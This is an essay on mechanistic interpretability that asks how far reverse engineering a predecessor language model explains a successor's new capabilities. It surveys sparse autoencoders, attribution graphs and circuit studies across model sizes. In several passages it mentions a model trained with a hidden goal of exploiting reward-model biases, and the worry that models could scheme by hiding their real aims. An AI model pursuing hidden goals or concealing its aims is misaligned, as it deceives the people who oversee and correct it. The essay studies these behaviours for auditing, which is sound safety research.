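# Newly acquired capabilities as the part of a successor model that earlier reverse engineering explains least

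## What does reverse engineering a language model produce, and what could be reused on the next model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work now concerns large language models, which are programs, such as Anthropic's Claude, that read text and continue it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A developer designs a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the model's skills by hand, and the finished weights come with no explanation, so researchers try to reverse engineer them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists three steps for doing this: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

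Researchers mostly reverse engineer one model at a time (the predecessor), and developers keep replacing their models with newer ones (the successors). A predecessor and its successor usually have a lot in common, so some of what researchers learned about the first may still be true of the second. But the successor may also do things that the predecessor could not, and analysis of the predecessor cannot have described mechanisms it did not contain. If the dangers of a new model come mainly from its new abilities, then earlier analysis explains the dangerous part of the model least. How serious this worry is depends on what the analysis consists of.

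### Features and superposition

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. These lists are the model's internal activity, and one can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A single number, or neuron, sometimes stands for one thing, but more often it stands for a mixture of things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

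Most current work therefore looks for features, which are directions in the space that stand for a recognisable property of the input or output. The classic example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language programs represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a model's activity as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The meaning of "feature" is not fully settled, and they consider three working definitions, leaning towards one without committing to it.

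A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored additional ones along directions that were no longer at right angles.

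The smallest case, in which features A and B share a single number, shows why this works. A is stored as +1 and B as −1. If only A is present, the stored number is 1. Reading it back along both directions gives 1 for A and −1 for B, and the network's last step removes the error by turning negative values into zero. If A and B are present together, they cancel and both are lost. Sharing a number therefore works as long as the two features seldom occur together, which is likely in language because many of its features are rare.

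Superposition is the reason that nobody can simply read the features off. The standard tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active entries from a long list. In symbols, it approximates an activity vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction and each *f* is the strength of that direction on this particular token. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing *x* badly and also for using large values of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using eight billion samples of its activity, and trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 entries. They studied one with 4,096 most closely.

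An SAE learns a list called a dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. The papers mostly call latents "features", but a latent is better thought of as a candidate feature. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some deep sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

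### Circuits, steering and probes

Explaining a language model requires identifying its circuits as well as its parts. A circuit is the small part of the computation that suffices to produce a given behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first built a replacement model, which stands in for part of the original and computes with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

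The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". There is also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The team tested it by suppressing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it produce something other than a capital.

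They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activity is called steering. It is the best evidence available that a feature affects the model's behaviour, because the effect appears in the original model's output.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept, collects the model's activity on examples with and without it, and fits a simple classifier that tells the two apart. Probes take little effort to train, but they can mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that contains a dog-head detector. The layer before it already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine those to predict dog heads very accurately. The researcher would then report a dog-head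 feature in a layer that has none. Probes also test only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. On this basis, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which finds the roles of the parts that exist, from concept-based work, which looks for parts that fit a role chosen in advance.

### The plan to list every feature

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues suggested that a full decomposition might give grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing cannot establish this, because nobody can try every input. Olah makes the same point about machine learning in general, which normally measures average performance on familiar data, whereas a safety claim is about the worst case on unseen data. Checking every possible state of the model's activity is no easier, because the volume of that space grows exponentially with the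 size of the model, as Bricken and colleagues note. They see no way to search it without first breaking it into independent pieces.

If everything the model does runs through a complete list of features, researchers could check the features instead of the inputs, even for problems that nobody had thought to look for. According to Elhage and colleagues, a useful check would show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Checking that the model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature wouldn't help, since any model that represents the world well will also represent deception. Olah calls the plan a "north star" and also a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working.

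Nobody is close to having such a list. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah considers an SAE that had resolved 13 million features in a Claude model, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred of these. By that reasoning, the full list would be at least a hundred times longer, or more than a billion features, and the missing features are the rare ones. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each thing a model can talk about has its own feature, and because the length of any list depends partly on the dictionary, since a larger one tends to break a broad latent into several narrower ones (feature splitting).

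### How much of a predecessor do researchers understand?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs, which trace circuits, gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team chose the prompts and judged for itself whether the insight was satisfying, so the figure does not measure how much of the model was explained. Even in the successful cases, they write, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

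Some of the gaps come from the method. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph contains error nodes that represent the difference and that nobody can interpret. The replacement also leaves out attention, the component that moves information from one token to another, and copies its behaviour from the original. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled that gap by explaining attention through interactions between features. The improved method may well work on a larger share of prompts, and the figure of a quarter is best treated as a dated result for one small model.

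Even if attribution graphs succeeded on a higher share of prompts, each graph would still cover only one prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that these graphs explain why a model behaved as it did on one example. Reasoning about the model as a whole requires dealing with interference weights, which they regard as a central obstacle. These weights are apparent connections between features that exist only because superposition makes the features overlap.

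Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods looked for a safety problem in a model and found none, this should lower one's suspicion of the model only very modestly, because there is a good chance that they missed it. Incomplete explanations also make it harder to tell what is new in a successor model. A mechanism that nobody can explain there may be new, or it may have been in the unexplained part of the old model all along.

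### What a new model does to the list

Suppose someone finished the list of one model's features, checked it, and concluded that no feature takes part in a dangerous circuit. A single exception would make that conclusion false, so a successor with the same features plus one more would need a new check. A narrower finding, such as "this model has a feature for Texas", is easier to reuse because it gives some reason to expect the same feature in the next model, whatever else that model contains.

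How much of the earlier work carries over depends on how the developer made the successor. If the developer trained the predecessor's weights further, the successor started out identical to the predecessor, and a direction that meant "Texas" before the extra training has a fair chance of meaning it afterwards. But the extra training can also build new features out of old ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "harmful request", which are active mainly in conversations between a person and the assistant. These features take input from many features for particular kinds of harmful content, which the model had learned earlier from general text. They conclude that fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, combined the older concepts into the new one. A list of features made before fine-tuning would therefore have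 included the particular kinds of harmful content but not the general concept of a harmful request.

Further training can also change how a model's features are connected. In the same paper, the team examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of satisfying the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. Features for those biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, relevant or not. The team thinks fine-tuning had linked these features to the assistant character. That connection made the model worrying, and checking the features one by one would not have found it.

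The other way to make a successor is to train it from scratch, starting from random weights. The old dictionary can then be useless even if the successor computes exactly the same thing. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment in which they multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix *M* and build its inverse into the weights that come next. The model's output stays the same, but each vector *x* has become *Mx*. A probe that used to compute *w*·*x* now computes *w*·*Mx*, which is in general a different number. The information is still there, but reading it requires finding a new direction. A real successor also differs in other ways, such as having more layers, more dimensions or different training data. One line of work tries to match the two models' features directly with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.

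### Four things that could carry over

"Carry-over" here means using results from the predecessor on the successor without repeating the analysis. Four things might carry over, and the Dallas example is enough to show how they differ.

One reusable product is the method of building a replacement model, drawing a graph and testing it by steering. There is good evidence that this method works on more than one model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the technique, develops it on an 18-layer language model before its application to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work, and Anthropic has released a library that draws the graphs for popular models whose weights are public. But reusing the method saves only the work of inventing it, because every new model needs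 its own replacement model and every prompt needs a new graph. Lindsey and colleagues say the method takes a lot of work to set up but little to use afterwards. They report that when a graph is readable at all, a trained person can usually get the overall picture within one or two hours, though validation can take longer.

Tools and labels are more specific. In the example, they are the dictionary of 30 million features, the label "Texas" on one of them, and any probe or steering direction taken from the dictionary. If these worked on the successor, much of the initial work would not need to be repeated. They are also the most likely to fail there, because they consist of directions in one model's space, so the thought experiment with the matrix fully applies to them.

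An algorithm describes how the model solves a task without referring to any direction. A successor could still use the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital" even if its features for Texas looked nothing like the old ones. Olah's essay calls this kind of repetition universality, a term that covers features as well as circuits, and argues that the value of studying a single model depends on it. If universality holds, each discovery is a "stable foothold" in future models. If it mostly fails, he writes, quoting an earlier paper of his, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

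The loosest thing researchers can reuse is an expectation about what to look for. Someone who has seen the Dallas graph knows to check whether a new model also uses an intermediate step, and someone who has read about the "harmful request" features can look for similar ones in the successor with a simple probe. Lindsey and colleagues think that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that simpler tools may suffice after that. But an expectation only helps researchers find the kinds of things that someone has already seen or imagined. Lindsey and colleagues also expect that mechanisms will become harder to predict as models grow more capable, and that researchers will need tools for exploring a model without a prior hypothesis.

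## What exactly is the argument, and which premises does it need?

The worry about successor models comes down to an argument with three premises:

1. What carries over from a predecessor to its successor is what the two models share.
2. The successor's new capabilities rest on mechanisms that the predecessor lacked.
3. Most of the successor's risk lies in its new capabilities.

If the predecessor lacked the mechanisms behind a new capability, the findings that carry over from it do not explain those mechanisms. If most of the risk also comes from new capabilities, then earlier reverse engineering explains least about the part of the successor that people most need to understand. Researchers may still be able to explain the new mechanisms well once they study them. But a developer who cites the analysis of an old model to show that a new one is safe would be offering evidence mostly about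 the part that poses less of the risk.

### What happens without each premise

Knowledge of the predecessor may also apply to parts that the two models don't share. If so, researchers could explain some new mechanisms with what they learned from old ones, even if every new capability came with new machinery. There is some reason to expect this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found the same abstract patterns in unrelated circuits. In one pattern, the model detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the two into neurons that respond to either. The team calls such a pattern a circuit motif, a term from biology, and thinks that understanding one motif helps researchers understand every circuit where it occurs. Someone who knew this motif might recognise it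 in a circuit that no earlier model contained.

The premise about sharing can also fail in the opposite direction. If findings don't carry over even to the parts that the models share, earlier work explains the old part of the successor no better than the new part. *Zoom In* suggests that if universality held completely, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features for every model. The argument applies best where universality holds only in part, so that some findings transfer and researchers have to learn the rest from scratch.

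A successor might do something alarming that its predecessor never did, using a circuit that researchers had already described. Earlier work could then explain the new capability, so the argument needs the premise that new capabilities come from new mechanisms.

Without the premise about risk, the gap in understanding remains but matters less. If a successor's main gain were a better command of Icelandic grammar, and its most dangerous ability were a knowledge of chemistry that its predecessor already had, earlier work would explain little of what was new, but this would matter little for safety. How much of the danger comes with new abilities is an empirical question.

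### A trivial reading and a substantive one

On one reading, the argument is true by the definition of "new", but uninteresting. Nobody can have analysed a mechanism before any model contained it.

The substantive reading is that knowing the old parts does not help explain the new ones. This claim could easily be false. To test it, two teams could try to explain the same new ability in a successor with the same methods and computing power, but only one would have a full account of the predecessor. If that team finishes no sooner and explains the ability no better, the substantive reading is right. If it does better, labels, known algorithms or expectations from the old model helped explain something the old model could not do.

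The premise about sharing has two readings that are easy to confuse. The weaker one, that a finding about a component applies only to models that have the component, is close to a truism. The stronger one is that nothing learned from the predecessor helps outside the shared components, and recurring motifs would count against it. A defender could answer that a motif found in both models is itself shared, so the premise survives. But a new circuit built on that motif is then not wholly new, which weakens the premise about new mechanisms. Whether or not we accept the defender's answer, some of the old knowledge helps with the new circuit.

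The size of that help matters. Recognising a motif might save a researcher an afternoon, or it might reveal most of what the circuit does. The trivial reading is consistent with both, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about safety has to defend the substantive reading.

### Shared mechanisms and understood mechanisms

Whether two models share a mechanism depends on what counts as the same mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. Trott lists five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

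To test this scheme, Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia, a family of small open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights. Across versions and sizes, the heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion tokens, but in different layers. Whether the models count as sharing this mechanism therefore often depends on whether they are compared by timing or by layer.

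The experiment did not test whether the heads do the same job, which Trott regards as the minimal standard. It measured where the heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions. The case was also about as easy as one could choose, because it involved a very simple component in models from one family trained on the same text. A commercial successor usually differs from its predecessor in more ways than these models differ from each other.

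A mechanism that two models clearly share may still be poorly understood. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written debate, discusses an attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The head appears to make the model less likely to repeat a word that has already occurred. In Nanda's view, this was then the best explanation of a single component across all kinds of text. When researchers restricted the head to this function, it kept 77% of its contribution to the model's performance, or 30–40% under a more specific version of the explanation. A successor with exactly the same head would also have the part that the explanation leaves out.

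The figures date from 2023, and newer methods may do better, but either way, two models can share a mechanism that researchers don't understand. The argument about successors needs the premise that researchers understand some of the shared mechanisms. Otherwise there would be no contrast between a familiar part of the successor and an unfamiliar one.

### Three ways for an ability to appear

A model can gain an ability through at least three different changes on the inside, and the argument does not apply to them equally.

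The argument is strongest for any features or circuits in the successor that have no counterpart in the predecessor. Researchers can still use their methods and their general sense of what to look for, but the earlier analysis contains no description of those features or circuits.

The successor may also have joined mechanisms that the predecessor already had (recombination). Lucius Bushnaq illustrates how this could work with a thought experiment in a comment on Greenblatt and colleagues' debate. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw whatever the numbers describe. The training data contained no unicorns, and the early layers cannot produce the numbers for one. But if a person sets the numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the later layers will draw it.

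Bushnaq uses the example to criticize sparse autoencoders, which might show a "giraffe" feature in a model's later layers even though those layers compute only with furriness and tail length. The example also applies to successor models. Suppose a successor's early layers had learned which numbers to set for a unicorn. The successor would have a new ability, but anyone who had reverse engineered the drawing half would already understand most of how it worked. They would be missing only the new link from unicorns to those numbers, so the argument holds only in part.

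An explanation that leaves out only a connection can still leave out the part that matters. The hidden-goal model that Lindsey and colleagues examined was worrying because of a connection between two parts, and someone could have understood both parts without knowing they were connected.

A third possibility is that the successor uses an old mechanism more reliably. Suppose a task needs twenty correct steps in a row and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. On a test, the second model would seem to have acquired a capability that the first lacked. If the task were breaking into a computer network, the second model might also be far more dangerous. Yet the same mechanism could be carrying out every step in both models.

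Trott's experiment provides a small, real example of an old mechanism being used more strongly. The larger Pythia models developed the same kind of backward-looking head slightly earlier than the smaller ones, and their strongest heads directed more of their attention to the preceding token. The argument has little force in cases like this, because a description of the old mechanism still describes the new one. But the old analysis may give no indication that the mechanism was about to become reliable enough to matter.

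The boundaries between these cases are unclear. For example, one could call the "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku new or a recombination of old ones, and the choice affects how much of the model counts as new.

### Weighting coverage by risk

A simple formula shows how the premises work together. Divide the successor into an old part, which it shares with the predecessor, and a new part. Let w be the share of the model's risk that lies in the new part. Let c_old be the fraction of the old part that earlier work explains, and c_new the fraction of the new part that it explains. If the risk within each part is spread evenly, then risk-weighted coverage, the share of the model's risk that lies in parts already explained, is

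C = (1 − w) × c_old + w × c_new

In an invented example, a successor shares 90% of its mechanisms with its predecessor, and earlier work explains 60% of those and none of the new ones. Raw coverage, which counts every mechanism equally, is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If 70% of the risk lies in the new part, risk-weighted coverage is only 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If the old knowledge also explains 30% of the new part, through recombined pieces or familiar patterns, risk-weighted coverage rises by 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points, to 39%.

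| Share of risk in the new part (w) | C if earlier work explains none of the new part | C if it explains 30% of the new part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 57% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% |
| 70% | 18% | 39% |
| 90% | 6% | 33% |

The premises about sharing and new mechanisms push c_new towards zero, and the premise about risk pushes w towards one. Coverage collapses only when both happen. If earlier work explained the new part as well as the old part, C would be 60% in every row, wherever the risk lay.

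The formula also helps decide where to put effort. With w at 70% and c_new at zero, explaining the old part completely would raise C from 18% to only 30%. Explaining 30% of the new part instead would raise C to 39%, although the new part contains just a tenth of the mechanisms. A plain count of mechanisms would favor work on the old part, which contains 36 of the 46 percentage points that remain unexplained in the example.

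C is not a measurement, because there is no agreed way to count mechanisms and w is a judgement about harms that may not have happened yet. The formula also requires that risk can be divided between parts, which is doubtful when a new mechanism makes an old one dangerous. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the sceptics of reverse engineering in the 2023 debate, make a related argument. Even if researchers turned an entire model into a huge program and understood every variable, they argue, unforeseen interactions among the variables might still add up to scheming, by which they mean deception that hides a model's real aims. On that view, a model could be unsafe even if C were 100%.

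### Who comes close to the argument, and who resists it

Several people have stated parts of the argument, usually in support of a different conclusion. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, presents a method for finding features that one model has and another lacks. It compares a modified version of a trusted model to a new edition of a trusted encyclopedia. Most of the new edition is identical to the old one, so an editor checks only the added entries, which are "the only place new errors could have been introduced". For models with different origins, the post uses the example of a French edition of an American encyclopedia, and says that its new articles carry the highest risk of errors and bias.

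That is close to the premise about risk, but the analogy has limits. Encyclopedia entries do not interact, whereas a new connection in a network can change what the old features do. The editor can also trust last year's edition because people have read it, while a developer may trust last year's model only because it has behaved well so far, which is a much weaker reason. Even if the analogy held perfectly, the additions would account only for the added risk, because any errors in the old entries would still be there.

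Jiralerspong and Bricken are more careful in their claims about models than about encyclopedias. One comparison can turn up thousands of features that only one model has, and they say that perhaps only a small fraction of these correspond to meaningful risks. They also think novelty helps an auditor by narrowing down where to look. So they too focus on what a new model adds, but they reject any suggestion that it must stay obscure.

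Greenblatt and Shlegeris come closer to weighting coverage by risk. Researchers can score an explanation by replacing a model's computation with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. A score of 0% matches a crude baseline, such as guessing each word from how common it is, and 100% matches the full model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris object that most of this scale measures ordinary competence. They estimate, while noting that the numbers need checking, that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. An explanation that captures 90% might then cover only "stuff which didn't present a safety concern".

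They also want reverse engineering to deal with "properties of transformative models that were not present in current LMs" (language models). This is very close to the argument about successors, but they were judging explanations of a single model and using weaker models as a yardstick. They were not considering how much findings from GPT-3.5 would help someone studying GPT-4.

Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the point about GPT-3.5 "compelling" but disagreed with the standard the sceptics drew from it. He doubted that an explanation has to reach anything like 99% to be useful. He suggested that some of the lost performance comes from the test itself, which disturbs the rest of the model. He also thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where the newer model is right and the older one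 wrong, rather than from a slight improvement everywhere. If so, the important new part is small, and researchers might be able to study it directly. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse engineer models fully and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

The debate also produced a way to test explanations of new abilities. Researchers would choose a task on which the newer model clearly beats the older one and measure how much of the advantage an explanation can account for. In the sceptics' example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, so an explanation that reached 40% would account for two-thirds of the difference. The sceptics would have been impressed by such a result and expected it to be very hard to get. A version of this test could measure c_new if the explanation used only what researchers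 had learned from the older model.

In an essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the related complaint that AI as a whole is ahead of the effort to understand it and is advancing very quickly. His claim is about speed, and could be true even if every finding carried over perfectly to successor models. The argument about successors adds that the findings may be about the wrong things by the time researchers have them.

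Trott considers the objection that automated tools might soon find circuits in each new model quickly, leaving little need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that a theory of what makes models similar would still be worth having as a measure of scientific progress and a vocabulary for comparing results. For safety, though, the old findings would still explain little about a model's new capabilities, but fast and reliable automation would give developers less reason to rely on them.

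## Do the algorithms found in small models recur in larger ones?

A good way to test the premise that models share algorithms is to compare models that one developer has trained at several sizes, usually with the same design and training text. If an algorithm doesn't recur even among models this similar, it is unlikely to recur in the next generation.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, the family of open models that Trott used. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens and published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in the snapshots of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They measured the performance of models with up to 12 billion weights, but finding circuits in the largest ones would have taken too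 much computing power.

They used four tasks that other researchers had already studied in other models:

- complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (known as indirect object identification)
- choose the pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" for Paul
- complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32
- choose "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

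To find a circuit, the team treated a model as a network of attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) and MLPs (which process each token separately). They prepared a corrupted version of each prompt. For the first task, the corrupted sentence has Mary giving the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". They estimated how much the model's output would change if a connection carried activity from the corrupted sentence instead of the original. Finally, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance while everything outside the set carried corrupted activity.

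A circuit found this way can leave up to a fifth of the performance unexplained. The team also notes that there is no definitive way to check whether a circuit is complete.

### How the models find "Mary"

Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for the John and Mary sentence in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis in the Pythia model with 160 million weights and found three steps:

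1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Duplicate-token heads attend from a word to its earlier occurrence. Induction heads attend to whatever came after the earlier occurrence, which here is the word "and".
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use this information to produce a signal that directs later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads follow that signal, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads, which do not depend on the signal, lower the score of the repeated name.

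To test whether other models used the same algorithm, the team measured what share of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. For example, they calculated what share of earlier heads' total influence on the name-mover heads came from S-inhibition heads. They did this throughout training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. No model switched to a clearly different algorithm once the circuit had formed.

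This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm recurs across a seventeenfold range of sizes, but weaker evidence that the details do. A share of 50% means that half of the effect comes from heads that do not fit the description. The test for the first step was also lenient, since it counted any head with an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates. The smallest model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 Small by lowering the score of "Mary" but help the Pythia models by lowering the score of "John", so someone who carried the label over from GPT-2 Small would have recognised the heads but wrongly expected them to hurt performance on the task.

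### The algorithm stays while the heads change

The types of head appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Name-mover heads emerged after two to eight billion tokens, as the models began to succeed at the task or just before. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn tasks sooner when they come up more often in the training text. This would explain the similar timing, since every Pythia model was trained on the same text, but a successor trained on different text could then develop these heads at different points.

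Individual heads were much less stable. In the model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence ("12" after "11"), lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in another layer took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same. A developer who trained a predecessor further might therefore be able to keep the diagram of the algorithm but would have to check again which heads performed each step.

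Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both the John and Mary task and verb agreement, and 0.9 for the years task. These figures are rough because they rest on a handful of models. The team found that larger models had more heads doing the same job, rather than heads with more specialised jobs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the share of connections in the circuit fell from about 30% in the smallest Pythia model to about 3% in the one with 1.4 billion weights. This is compatible with circuits growing, because a large model has so many more connections that its circuit can contain more parts and still be a smaller fraction of the whole.

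How much the number of heads involved in a task grows with model size may also depend on the model's design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many heads must be disabled to do 80% of the possible damage to a task. For repeating a sequence seen earlier in the prompt, the count was 22 in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 28 in the one with 6.9 billion, but only 6 in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. Venkatesh attributes the difference to a design in which several heads share some components, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data.

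For the John and Mary task, the most important head was in layer 23 of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in the first layer of the two larger ones. The algorithm could have changed, or damage to the first layer could simply spoil the input to every later layer. Counting heads is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The study could only include abilities that the models shared

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do. All but the weakest model ended training at about the same level of performance, so making a model larger barely improved its performance on them. The study therefore shows that larger models tend to use the same algorithms for old abilities. In the formula for risk-weighted coverage, this bears on how much of a successor's old part earlier work explains (c_old), not how much of its new part (c_new).

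The one small exception was the model with 70 million weights. It never learned the John and Mary task, so the task was a new ability for the larger models in its family. But the team left this model out of the comparison of algorithms because it had not learned the task.

This selection effect is hard to avoid. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states the usual rule that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so. The rule is sensible, because there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an answer the model does not give. But it means that comparisons of circuits for one task across several model sizes leave out the models that fail, and so cover only shared abilities. To find out how much knowledge of small models helps explain new abilities, researchers need to apply that knowledge to something only a large model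 can do.

Tigges and colleagues say that tasks small models cannot do may well behave differently, since such tasks can allow a greater variety of solutions. Even easy tasks show signs of this variety. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares two models on a task built from the patterns ABA and ABB. The model with half a million weights became accurate at the same time as it showed signs of using an abstract rule. The model with 86 million weights reached 95% accuracy much sooner but showed those signs only after about 6.5 times as much training, and until then it apparently relied on statistical regularities. The delay occurred only with small vocabularies, but it shows that models can score equally well while using different mechanisms.

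A single model may use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another, such as sentences with three people instead of two. In all three models it covers, the John and Mary task has pairs of versions where neither version's circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences for this task, so the recurrence they found may hold only for sentences like those.

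### A task that only the largest Chinchilla model could do

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying a new ability in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They tested Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family of models on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. The model with 70 billion weights chose the right letter 68% of the time. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. These smaller models also failed on artificial questions that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given word.

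The team used three techniques that researchers had developed on much smaller models, and all three worked. They identified 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the right answer. When the team replaced these components' activity on one question with their activity from another, the model mostly gave the other question's answer.

The main part of the circuit has two stages. One group of heads moves information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. A second group, which the team calls "correct letter" heads, uses this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

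Earlier findings were a mixed guide to this circuit. The heads attend to the letters themselves, so the team ruled out an algorithm suggested by earlier work on induction heads, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its option and then reads the letter off the right option. Work on GPT-2 Small was more helpful. It had shown that some heads act as backups for others, which gave the team a possible explanation for some confusing measurements. The earlier methods carried over better than the expectations about which algorithm the model would use, and the team still had to find that algorithm by examining the model.

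They then tried to describe exactly what the correct letter heads compute. They could compress the signals that decide where each head attends into three dimensions without loss. They guessed that these dimensions encoded "the Nth item in a list" and tested the guess by changing the prompt. Changing the punctuation between the options had no significant effect. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the simplified description recovered only a third to a half of the effect it should have had. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So even within a single model and a very narrow kind of question, the description was only partly right for other letters and was wrong for numbers.

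### Other models that answer multiple-choice questions

Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use the same algorithm. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examined three models from different developers and also found that a small set of attention heads promotes the answer letter. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models sometimes first favoured A to D and switched to the given labels only in late layers. Something similar might explain why the account of Chinchilla's heads broke down for random letters, though the study did not include Chinchilla.

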